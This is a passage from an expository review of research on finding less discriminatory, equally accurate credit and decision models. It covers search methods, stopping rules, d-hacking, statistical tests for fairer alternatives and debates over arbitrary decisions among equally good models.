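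The theorem guarantees a zero-disparity rule that is at least as useful, but this lender can't use it. With only one yes-or-no input, the lender can remove the disparity only by treating everyone alike, which has a utility of zero. Approving some people at random doesn't help, because utility falls in proportion to disparity. Laufer and colleagues warn that a reasonable model can't achieve every combination of utility and disparity the theorem allows. The theorem refutes the claim that accuracy always requires disparity, but it can't show that a particular lender has a fairer model available.

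### Why the least disparate rule is hard to find

Even a lender who knows everyone's true chance of repaying may struggle to find the rule with the least disparity. Applicants with identical inputs, who share a profile, must get the same decision, so the lender has to approve or refuse each profile as a whole. If the two groups are the same size, approving a profile changes the disparity in proportion to the number of its members in group 1 minus the number in group 2. If this difference is 5, 3, −4 and −8 for four profiles, approving the first, second and fourth gives a disparity of zero. With 60 profiles, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

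Subset sum is the classic hard problem of finding numbers in a given list of whole numbers that add up to zero. Laufer and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into a population of applicants, so that a method for finding a less disparate rule would also solve subset sum. They conclude that deciding whether such a rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

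This is a weak excuse for not searching, because Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the lowest disparity. A close approximation is good enough if an alternative has to reduce the disparity by some minimum amount to count. The method assumes that the lender knows each profile's true chance of repaying, which a real lender has to estimate.

### Retraining and selecting

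The simplest search is to train many models in the usual way and pick the one with the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues tried this on the Adult data, American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the same kind of model on bootstrap samples of the training data. From each set of up to 100 models, they chose the one with the lowest disparity on a separate evaluation sample. They then compared it with the average model in the set on test data.

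The table shows the results for sets of 100 models, averaged over 2,000 repetitions.

| Model | What varied | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant. The random forests also became slightly more useful, although they were not selected for utility. Logistic regression and the single tree became less useful, though the tree's loss was not significant. The single tree probably gained most because, as Breiman had noticed, trees change a lot when the training data change, so the 100 trees varied more.

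On the German Credit data, which have only 1,000 records, none of the searches significantly reduced the disparity, which was small to begin with. Both data sets are standard benchmarks, so the experiment shows that simple retraining can reduce disparity but doesn't establish how much a typical lender would gain.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around American fair lending, found that firms differ widely in how they search for fairer models. A few interviewees described training thousands of models with different design choices and selecting the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best.

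*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations with fewer resources compare families of models, such as logistic regression and random forests, before tuning any of them. It demonstrates this on American mortgage data from 2021. This first step is inexpensive, but an organisation that tries only a handful of models with standard settings can easily miss a fairer one.

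### What a deliberate search can gain

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* compares random selection with a deliberate search. In its analysis, a model is any assignment of yes or no to the people in the data, and a model is good if its expected accuracy is within ε of the best possible. As in the earlier example with uncertain applicants, reversing a decision lowers expected accuracy least when the person's chance of repaying is near 50%.

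The search reduces selection-rate disparity by reversing approvals in the favoured group and refusals in the other, starting with the least certain cases in each. Every reversal within a group closes the gap by the same amount, so the program only has to determine how many to make in each group. The search takes little more time than sorting the list of people. This speed doesn't contradict the hardness result, because here the program can decide each person's case separately instead of approving or refusing whole profiles.

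*Be Intentional About Fairness!* tested the search on three data sets. On German Credit and the health records of 184,308 people, the search removed the disparity completely with a loss of less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On Adult, the loss was slightly more than two points. The disparity was between men and women in German Credit and Adult, and between people over and under 60 in the health data.

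Models drawn at random did much worse. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would cut the disparity by 46%. On the health data, sampling at random from all possible assignments was not very effective, but sampling only logistic regressions worked better.

For the 1,000 people in German Credit, the paper's formula gives on the order of 10⁵⁵ good assignments at a tolerance of half a point. At least one of them has no disparity, but in most of them the reversals affect both groups in both directions and largely cancel out. So despite the large number of good models, a developer who picks one at random is unlikely to improve fairness much.

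These gains are an upper limit on what a lender could achieve. Reversing the least certain decisions in each group effectively gives the two groups different cut-offs, for example approving applicants in one group at a 45% chance of repaying and in the other at 55%. A model that can't use group membership may be unable to do this, and the law may forbid models that use it.

The reversals may also fall mainly on one group. Removing the disparity in German Credit changed the decision for 11.6% of women but 3.3% of men. Women are the smaller group there, so each reversal among them changes their approval rate more.

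### Minimising disparity when some outcomes are unknown

A developer can also build the search into the training of real models. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, set the problem up as

minimise disparity(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ ε,

where f is a model and ε is the highest acceptable loss, for example 1% more than the loss of the model now in use. Most earlier methods did the reverse and minimised the loss subject to a limit on disparity. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender can more easily say how much performance it is willing to lose than how much disparity is acceptable.

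Their algorithm, FaiRS, puts a price on loss and repeatedly trains a model to minimise

disparity + price × (loss − ε).

If the models so far lose more accuracy on average than allowed, the penalty for lost accuracy goes up, and if they lose less, it goes down. The result is a random mixture of models, which a further step reduces to a mixture of at most two.

FaiRS can also deal with selective labels, as when a lender sees whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A model that looks fair among borrowers may be unfair among all applicants. Coston and colleagues therefore train a separate model on the funded loans to predict default, and use its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. In a second version, they use these predictions for the funded applicants too.

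This assumes that, among people with the same recorded information, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would default, and that everyone had some chance of getting a loan. If loan officers refused people because of something they heard in an interview and did not write down, the refused applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with the same recorded information.

The researchers tested FaiRS on 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers aimed to reduce the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. With the predicted outcomes filled in, FaiRS reduced this difference while ranking applicants by risk about as well as the models it started from. It also achieved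 smaller disparities than another method that reweights the training data. Tests on the funded applicants alone understated the disparities of all the methods.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the data set suggests. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults. They based the simulation on a fifth of the applications, a sample that would typically contain only about 13 real defaults. The simulated decisions also depended only on recorded information, so the test can't show what happens when loan officers know things that aren't in the file.

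Coston and colleagues also used FaiRS to audit COMPAS. They found the lowest and highest disparity among logistic regressions that were based on age and number of prior offences and had a loss within 1% of that of COMPAS. The figures below are the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus that for white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
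|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

On every measure, COMPAS had a larger disparity than any of these good models, so its accuracy can't justify the whole difference. Some good models gave Black defendants a lower average risk overall, but all of them gave Black defendants a higher average risk among people who did not reoffend. A developer limited to these models and this tolerance could therefore remove the overall disparity, but not the disparity among people who did not reoffend. The data do not cover people who remained in jail, and the audit does not correct for this.

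### Finding the fairest linear credit model

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) argues that a lender can't sensibly use a random mixture of models, because a rejected applicant could reapply until the mixture picked a model that approves the application. It also criticises methods that replace the number of mistakes with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise. Such a method may fail to find a fairer model only because it minimises the substitute rather than the number of mistakes.

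Their own method searches for a single linear model and counts the actual mistakes. It minimises the false-negative gap subject to two limits: the new model must not refuse a larger share of good borrowers than the present one, or approve a larger share of defaulters. Two models can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes, and the two kinds cost the lender different amounts. If a default costs L and a repaid loan earns R, approving someone is profitable when the chance of repayment is at least

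L / (L + R).

If a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, the cut-off is 75%.

The method gives each person in the data a variable that is 1 if the model makes a mistake about them and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose optimisation program then searches for the weights with the smallest gap. It also calculates a lower bound on the gap for any linear model on those data. If the best model found reaches this bound, no linear model has a smaller gap. An auditor can therefore use the method to show whether a fairer linear model exists.

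Gillis and colleagues carried out 18 audits, covering three data sets, two types of original model (logistic regression and random forest) and three situations: normal lending, stricter lending, and a population that repays less often. They trained the original model on 60% of the records, searched for an alternative on 20% and tested it on the rest. In 14 audits, the program proved within an hour that it had found the best linear model.

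On the FICO data, the two groups were people with a thin file (little credit history) and people without one. A thin file is not a protected characteristic, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one. The logistic regression had a false-negative gap of 13.9 points, and the search found a linear model with a gap of 3.3 points. On the audit data, the new model also refused fewer good borrowers (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved fewer defaulters (8.6% instead of 9.6%). The program ran out of time before it could prove that no better model exists.

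Starting from a random forest with a gap of only 1.4 points, the search removed the gap completely. For these comparisons, the researchers let each error rate rise by half a point, since a linear model might not match a forest exactly.

The gains on German Credit look less trustworthy. In normal lending, the gap fell from 12.3 points to zero and the share of good borrowers refused fell from 36.2% to zero. But this model has 56 inputs and was fitted to only 200 people, so it probably fitted quirks of that sample. Across all 18 audits, 15 of the reductions in disparity also appeared in the test data.

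### The range of fairness among small models

A developer may want a model that is both fair and readable. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, add a limit on size to the same kind of search:

minimise the disparity between group 1 and group 2, subject to size ≤ α and loss ≤ best loss + ε.

Disparity can be negative here, so the model with the lowest disparity is the one that most favours one group. Searching for the highest disparity gives the model that most favours the other group. If the range between the two disparities includes zero, the good models of that size may include a fair one; otherwise, they all favour the same group. The program finds both models without listing the ones in between.

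Langlade and colleagues tried this on point scores and on decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. In this version, each node compares a weighted sum of several variables with a cut-off, so a single node can be as complicated as a whole point score.

Their tolerance is a share of the gap between the best model's loss and the loss from always predicting the more common outcome. If these losses are error rates of 16% and 22%, a tolerance of 10% allows an error rate of up to 16.6%.

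The table shows results for 29,986 credit card customers in Taiwan. A negative disparity means the model predicts default more often for women than for men. The figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point score, up to 15 weights | −16.0 to 5.9 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Point score, up to 9 weights | No good model | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
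| Decision diagram, up to 7 nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Decision diagram, up to 4 nodes | −27.2 to 18.1 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

With 15 weights, the good point scores range from clearly favouring men to moderately favouring women, even at the tightest tolerance. With nine weights and a tolerance of 10%, the whole range is below zero. Across their experiments, Langlade and colleagues report a wide range of fairness within less than 1% of the best training accuracy.

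They conclude from this that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for point scores that small. The data do not support such a strong claim, because the figures are averages over five random samples of 500 people, and the upper end of −0.9 has a standard deviation of 10.8 points. In some of the samples, a nine-weight score could probably have had no disparity or favoured women. The program can prove that its answer is right for a given sample, but not for customers in general.

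Langlade and colleagues also suggest that a firm could defend a disparity as necessary if every sufficiently small model has one. But the size limit itself may cause the disparity, as it seems to here, and a firm that set the limit could have set a higher one. A slightly longer point score might still be easy to read.

On the Adult data, which sex a score favoured could depend on the fairness measure. At a tolerance of 20%, all the point scores with fewer than 20 weights predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. Among people who really had high incomes, some of these scores did so more often for women. On COMPAS, a score with five weights predicted reoffending at least 18.7 percentage points more often for African-Americans than for other defendants, even at the most lenient tolerance. Anyone who insists on a very small model should therefore check how a few more weights would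 change the disparity.

### Selecting a finished model or training for fairness

Reports that models can be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy are older than most of these methods. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied how public programmes choose whom to help when resources are limited in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020). An earlier project on social services to keep people out of jail in Los Angeles had found a negligible trade-off, and they found the same in several other policy areas. The result held across different amounts of resources, periods and relative sizes of protected groups. It is consistent with the theorem by Laufer and colleagues, because such outcomes are usually hard to predict, which leaves plenty of room for fairer decisions.

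There are several ways to aim for fairness directly instead of choosing among finished models, and Samad and colleagues sort them by when they take place:

- **Before training**, a developer can change the data, for example by giving some records more weight. This works with any kind of model but can distort the data.
- **During training**, the developer can add a fairness goal or limit, as Coston and colleagues do. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) likewise treats fairness and performance as joint goals when training boosted trees. This may give the best balance between the two, but it requires control over the training and often works for only one kind of model.
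- **After training**, the developer can adjust the outputs, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. This is cheap and works even for a black box, but it can't add information that the original predictions lack.

Selecting a finished model is better when a developer can list all the good models. For small decision trees, programs such as SORTD or PRAXIS can supply the list, and the developer can calculate each tree's disparity and pick the tree with the lowest. This needs no special training, and the developer can filter the same list for readability or useful explanations. Selection also works well when ordinary training produces models with very different disparities. It uses group membership only to compare finished models, which some lawyers consider safer than using it in training.

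Training for fairness is better when the disparity is large and ordinary training rarely produces a fair model. Retraining reduced disparity by 0.6 to 4.5 points on Adult, while the constrained search by Gillis and colleagues reduced the gap on the FICO data by 10.6 points. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different data and measures. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* compares random and deliberate searches on the same data, and the deliberate search always did better, often by a wide margin.

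Choosing among models already trained takes less work, so a developer can start there. If one has an acceptable disparity, selecting it may be enough. If they all have much the same disparity, training more with new seeds is unlikely to help, and a constrained search is a better use of the time. Both methods require data on group membership, at least for the people used to measure the disparity. Without that data, a lender can't tell which of its equally accurate models is the fairest.

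## Deciding when to stop searching and checking that the gain is real

A developer who trains 100 equally accurate models and keeps the one with the smallest disparity could always train another that might be fairer, so the search needs a rule for when to stop. The developer also measures disparity on a sample of people, so the lowest of 100 measurements is probably low partly by chance. On new data, that model's disparity will tend to move back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

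### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose the true disparities of the 100 models average 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer measures them on 1,250 people from each group, and each model approves about half of these people. Each measurement then has a standard error of 2 points, so the measured disparities have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. The lowest of the 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the average, at 4.4 points, an apparent gain of 5.6 points. Real differences between the models account for only a fifth of the variance in the measurements, so only a fifth of that gain is real, and the chosen model's true disparity is about 8.9 points.

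With ten times as many people, the lowest measured disparity would be about 7.0 points, and that model's true disparity would be about 7.9. More evaluation data therefore gives a more accurate figure and a better choice of model. The calculation treats the errors as independent, but errors are partly correlated when models are tested on the same people, which makes the effect smaller.

In their retraining experiment, Laufer and colleagues also checked how often the model with the lowest disparity on the evaluation data also had the lowest disparity on the test data. With 100 models trained on Adult, this happened in 73% of repetitions for single trees but 30% for random forests that differed in their seed. On German Credit, it happened less than 2% of the time for every method, hardly better than the 1% expected from a random pick. Even a developer who searches honestly will often reject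 the model that later turns out to be the fairest, so rejecting it is weak evidence of bad faith.

### A rule for stopping

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat the search as a series of purchases. Each new model costs something to train and may reduce the disparity, and the developer should stop when the expected reduction is no longer worth the cost. Their rule works as follows:

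1. Fix a training procedure that includes some randomness, such as the seed or the training sample. Discard any model outside the accuracy tolerance.
2. Set a threshold, which is the cost of training one model divided by the value of reducing disparity by one unit (100 percentage points).
3. Train a model, measure its disparity, and note u, the lowest disparity so far.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat u, and another on the average size of the improvement if it does.
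5. Multiply the two limits. If the product is below the threshold, stop and keep the best model. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The product limits the expected gain because

expected gain = chance of an improvement × average size of an improvement.

A threshold of 0.001 suits a lender that values a one-point reduction in disparity at ten times the cost of training a model.

After t models (at least two), with a failure probability of δ, the limit on the chance of an improvement is

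1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

With 100 models and δ = 5%, the limit is 1 − 1,981^(−1/99), or 7.4%. The average chance that the next model beats the best so far is only about 1%, because each of 101 models is equally likely to be the best. The limit is higher because an unlucky search may have produced 100 poor models, which leaves more room for improvement. It also has to allow for a developer who checks the result after every model and stops whenever it looks convenient. If the number of models were fixed at 100 in advance, a limit of 3.0% would be enough. With the higher limit, the true chance exceeds the limit at some point in at most 5% of searches.

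The simplest limit on the improvement is u, because disparity can't fall below zero. If u is 0.05 after 100 models and the chance of improvement is at most 7.4%, the expected gain is at most 0.05 × 0.074 = 0.0037, so the search continues. If it finds no better model, it stops when the upper limit on that chance falls below 2%. With stronger assumptions about the models, it can stop earlier.

| Assumption | Limit on the improvement | Value when u = 0.05 | Models needed |
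|---|---|---|---|
| None | u | 0.05 | 452 |
| At low disparities, better models are no more common than worse ones | u/2 | 0.025 | 205 |
| No model has a disparity below 0.03 | u − 0.03 | 0.02 | 158 |

The developer has to defend the last two assumptions as judgements, because the search may not reveal what the very best models look like. Without those two assumptions, a lender whose best model still has a disparity of 20 points would need about 2,100 models. The search always ends eventually, and at this threshold it ends by about 12,400 models.

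### When the developer sees only measured disparities

The guarantee so far assumes that the developer knows each model's true disparity. With finite data, the best model's measured disparity is usually lower than its true disparity. The guarantee still holds if this gap does not shrink, on average, when the search finds a new best model.

Suppose the lowest measured disparity falls from 5 points to 4. If the gap grows from 1 point to 1.5, the true disparity falls from 6 to 5.5, so the true gain is smaller than the measured one. If the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, the true disparity falls from 8 to 5. A limit on the measured gain then doesn't limit the true gain. Ordinary regression to the mean makes the gap grow, because the most extreme measurements tend to contain the most luck. (The inequality for this condition in the paper points the wrong way, and the proof works only in the direction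 given here.)

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on Adult, on employment records from Alabama (Folktables) and on mortgage applications from New York (HMDA). They used logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They treated each full data set as the whole population so that they could measure the true disparities. They then drew 3,000 records from it and trained 5,000 models on them, and did this 45 times for each combination of data and method. The highest and lowest disparities often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

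After about 60 models, adding another reduced the true disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. The stopping rule can't confirm this so early. With 60 models and a lowest disparity of 5 points, its upper bound on the expected gain is still almost 0.6 points. The rule generally ran for tens of models longer than a developer with full knowledge would have, and it did worse for logistic regression and on the mortgage data. A version that estimates the size of the improvement from the models themselves was no better, because the estimate uses up part of the 5% failure probability.

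When Hays and colleagues gave the rule the true disparities, its limits almost never failed. With measured disparities on Folktables, the limits failed in 38% of searches for random forests, far above the 5% target, and in 16% and 20% for the other two methods. They failed in 0.6% to 8% of searches on Adult and in none on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial set-up, in which a measured disparity often identifies a single model in the pool. This explanation is plausible, but their check does not support it because they tested the condition with the inequality reversed. Until someone resolves this, a developer should use the rule to decide when to stop, then measure the gain on fresh data.

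The experiments also suggest that computing cost is a poor reason to stop early on small data sets. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, so using a threshold of 0.001 would mean valuing a one-point reduction in disparity at less than a tenth of a cent. Either the cost has to include staff time and reviews, or the threshold should be much lower. Hays and colleagues expect that on a lender's much larger data sets, training would cost more and the models would vary less.

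### What the stopping certificate does not cover

The result of the calculation can serve as a certificate that more training is unlikely to be worthwhile, but only for the procedure the developer fixed in advance. In the assumption-free version, the number of models needed depends only on the threshold, the failure probability and the lowest disparity so far. A lender could therefore obtain a certificate by retraining a logistic regression hundreds of times with changes that hardly affect it, even if other variables, other model classes or a search that directly minimises disparity might achieve a much lower disparity. The developer can make the certificate cover more by letting the procedure choose at random among several algorithms and settings.

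The models must also be independent draws, so the developer can't use early results to guide later training. This excludes many deliberate searches. For linear models, a proof of optimality from Gillis and colleagues' method is stronger evidence.

The certificate applies to the gain from each additional model. In the example with 452 models, the chance that the next one is better is at most 2%, but the chance that at least one of the next 50 is better could be as high as 64%. The certificate shows only that those 50 models are unlikely to be worth trying.

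### Measured and projected performance

Suppose an outsider presents a rival model that is as accurate as the lender's and has a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues show that comparing the two on the available records is not enough, because if no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on one data set and zero disparity on another.

The proof uses a contrived rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the records from before the lender deployed its model, and approves everyone who applied afterwards. This rule would pass a natural test, because the outcomes needed to measure accuracy come mostly from the older records, while anyone can calculate approval rates among recent applicants. But the rule has only memorised past outcomes and would be useless for the next applicant.

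Nobody would accept such a rule, but no clear boundary separates it from ordinary overfitting. A nearest-neighbour model also fits its training data perfectly, as do large enough neural networks. Held-out data normally reveals the problem, but in a dispute both sides may already have seen all the records.

Laufer and colleagues therefore propose comparing projected performance, which is how well each model can reasonably be expected to do on future applicants. An alternative model counts as less discriminatory if its projected accuracy is at least as high as the original's and its projected disparity is significantly lower. For two models of the same class, performance on representative data is a fair basis for the projection. If a complex neural network outperforms a simple logistic regression on data its developer has seen, the result is harder to interpret, and someone has to judge how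 much of the advantage will last.

The choice of data also affects whether a lender appears to be at fault. Suppose a lender has two models that look identical during development and picks one at random. A year later, the other model has a smaller disparity on the new applicants. The later data can help the lender decide which model to use from now on, but the lender could not have known the result when it chose. Laufer and colleagues therefore prefer the earlier data for judging whether the lender did anything wrong.

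### D-hacking

Selective reporting can make a small or accidental gain look large. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, means choosing a model because it looks fair on particular samples, when that fairness does not carry over to other people. It can be deliberate or accidental.

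They trained four kinds of model to reduce the difference in approval rates between male and female mortgage applicants in the Boston area. In one experiment, they split the data at random in ten different ways. In another, they trained and tested the models in Suffolk County, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The table shows the disparities in percentage points.

| Model | Average over ten splits | Best split for logistic regression | Suffolk County | More rural area |
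|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average disparity, but on one of the ten splits it had the smallest. A firm that reported only that split could present its worst model as its best. In the second experiment, every model's disparity rose in the new area, and the random forest lost its narrow lead to the support vector machine. More data from Suffolk County would not have revealed these changes.

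A firm can also make a model look better by changing the test instead of the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes reporting only the fairness measures on which a model does well, or adding and removing the characteristics that define the groups. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found that evaluation choices alone can give the same model very different fairness scores, and suggested reporting the results for all reasonable combinations of choices. *X-Hacking* (2025) describes the equivalent for explanations.

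### Testing whether a fairer alternative exists

A sound test has to use different data to find a better model and to check that it is better. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that no permitted model improves on the present one by stated amounts in both accuracy for each group and fairness. The analyst searches for a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The bootstrap gives a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the hypothesis is true.

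A single split could give a low p-value by luck, so the analyst repeats the whole process on many splits and takes the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the median must be below 2.5%. If the null hypothesis is true, on average at most 2.5% of splits give a p-value that low, so the chance that at least half of them do is no more than 5%. Using the median also makes it harder to cheat by choosing a favorable split. An analyst who could report the best of 20 independent splits at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of a false positive.

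Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital algorithm that selects patients for an intensive care-management programme. They found that the algorithm could be made much fairer without losing accuracy, but could not establish that it could be made much more accurate without losing fairness. The test works with almost any search method and any restriction on the models, but a poor search may miss a candidate that exists.

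*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) presents another test, which does not need a candidate model but assumes that the analyst knows everyone's outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the test to cases such as lending, where refused applicants have no recorded outcome.

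Each decision rule has an error rate in each of two groups and a disparity. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Plotted in three dimensions, the results of all possible rules form a solid shape without dents. A second region contains every result at least as good as the present model's, with the present model's result on its edge. If the two regions touch only at that point, a flat plane can separate them and no better rule exists. No plane can separate them if they overlap, so the test measures the overlap and uses a form of bootstrap to judge whether chance could explain it.

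Liu and colleagues deal with missing outcomes by giving more weight to funded applicants who resemble those the lender refused. If the lender funded one in four applicants with a certain record, each funded applicant with that record counts as four. This method relies on much the same assumptions as FaiRS, and can fail if loan officers used information that isn't in the file.

The paper therefore also considers the worst case, in which every missing outcome would have matched the present model's prediction. If a better rule exists even then, one particular alternative has no more disparity than the present model and is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result covers yes-or-no outcomes, ordinary error rates and selection-rate disparity. It requires that, for every kind of applicant, the records include some people who repaid and some who defaulted.

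The approach is more realistic than the earlier theorem by Laufer and colleagues, because its rules can use only recorded inputs rather than perfect foresight. But the rules can still be too complicated to learn from the lender's data, or for anyone to read. A positive result therefore justifies searching harder but doesn't supply a finished model. The paper is preliminary, and the statistical test for the worst case, the software and the first applications are still in development.

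### A checking procedure

For most developers, these methods come down to a few habits:

1. **Write the plan first.** It should state the fairness measure, the groups, the accuracy tolerance, the training procedure and the stopping threshold. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend registering fairness tests in advance.
2. **Divide the data into three parts.** Use one to train the models, one to choose among them and one to report the result. Open the third part only after making the choice. Anyone who goes back to choose again after seeing it needs new data.
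3. **Record every model tried.** The record should include rejected models, failed runs and all the splits. A reader can interpret a reduction of three points only after learning whether it was the best of five attempts or 5,000.
4. **Report an interval for the gain.** Compare the old and new models on the same people, and do the same for accuracy.
5. **Keep measuring after deployment.** Check approval rates as applications arrive and accuracy as outcomes become known.

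The interval in the fourth step can be calculated by scoring each person +1 if only the new model approves them, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The reduction in disparity is the disadvantaged group's average score minus the other group's. In an example with 1,000 people in each group, 8% of the disadvantaged group gain approval and 2% lose it, while 5% of the other group gain it and 5% lose it. The reduction is 6 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. If there are too few data to divide into three, the repeated splits used by Auerbach and colleagues are a good substitute, although they test the search as a whole rather than one finished model.

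Monitoring also needs enough applicants to detect a change. With 500 applicants a month from each group and about half approved, the monthly disparity has a standard error of about 3 points. A jump from 9 points to 31, like the one in the Boston experiment, would be obvious in the first month. A drift of 2 points would take about ten months of applications to detect.

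## Treating people on whom the good models disagree

A lender that has chosen a model and checked that its advantages are real will still refuse some applicants whom an equally good model would have approved. The lender has to decide whether it owes these people anything and, if so, what to do about their cases.

### Whether an arbitrary choice wrongs anyone

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that arbitrary decisions are wrong in themselves. A decision-maker can be arbitrary by applying a rule inconsistently or by following a rule that has no good reason behind it, such as picking a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. When the stakes are high, they argue, decision-makers owe people a justification out of respect for their interests. Few people would accept a lender that decided applications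 by flipping coins, even if applicants could try another lender.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single private firm doesn't wrong people merely by using an arbitrary rule. In their view, a lender's rule is arbitrary if it serves the lender's aims badly, but applicants have no right to have the lender pursue those aims efficiently. The rule wrongs them only if it has some other fault, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good model can't be arbitrary by this definition.

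Creel and Hellman argue that the harm comes from many decision-makers excluding the same people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Creel and Hellman's example of hiring. One employer with odd criteria does little harm, because applicants can look elsewhere. If every employer buys the same screening software, the same people may find no job. Researchers call this repeated exclusion outcome homogenization.

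Suppose 100 good borrowers each apply to five lenders, and half of all good models would refuse each borrower. If the lenders share one model, about 50 borrowers get five refusals. If each lender independently picks its own good model, a borrower gets five refusals with probability 1/32, so only about three do. The lenders refuse about 250 applications in both cases, but picking models independently spreads the refusals across more borrowers. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because lenders that train on similar credit files tend to make similar mistakes.

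The two views differ mainly about a single firm in a competitive market. They agree more when there is only one decision-maker, such as a court or a benefits agency, because people cannot take their case elsewhere.

In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) consider the stronger claim that each person could demand the most favourable decision any good model would give. They compare this to the presumption of innocence. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would default, and five models each approve all 80 good borrowers plus a different four of the defaulters. Each model is 96% accurate. A lender that approves everyone approved by at least one model will approve all 20 defaulters, and its accuracy will fall to 80%. Sokol and colleagues found such losses on real data, especially with flexible models. The rule also penalises lenders for searching carefully, since a lender that trains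 more models will find more people with a claim to approval. It is easier to defend in criminal justice, where a wrongly harsh decision is much worse than a wrongly lenient one.

### What lay people think

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults online. Each participant read about one of eight uses of a model, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers, and rated how fair the system was. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes contradicted the first, and rated the system again.

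On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the model's decisions fell by only 0.12 points, and the average rating of whether it was appropriate to use a model at all rose by only 0.13.

Participants had much clearer preferences about what to do when the models disagree. They were repeatedly shown two possible responses and asked to pick one. They chose "let a human expert decide" 79.5% of the times it appeared, and more often when the stakes were high. They chose a random decision only 27.9% of the time. They disliked using the first model, but usually preferred it to a random decision. Training a more complex model was fairly popular.

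As Meyer and colleagues note, someone who encounters the system only once has little reason to prefer the first model to a coin flip, because the outcome is unknown and fairly arbitrary either way. Participants may have valued predictability, or assumed that a model's choice must have some basis. They may also have imagined an ideal expert, since the survey gave no information about how consistent human experts are. The cases were hypothetical, and no participant learned that their own result depended on the choice of model. The survey is useful evidence about which procedures people will accept, but it can't show whether an arbitrary choice wrongs them.

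Sending every disputed case to a person may also be impractical. Good linear models disagreed on 44% of people in the COMPAS data, and having humans review that many cases would remove much of the saving from automation. Meyer and colleagues suggest first combining models to reduce the disagreement, then sending only the remaining cases to a human.

### Averaging and abstaining

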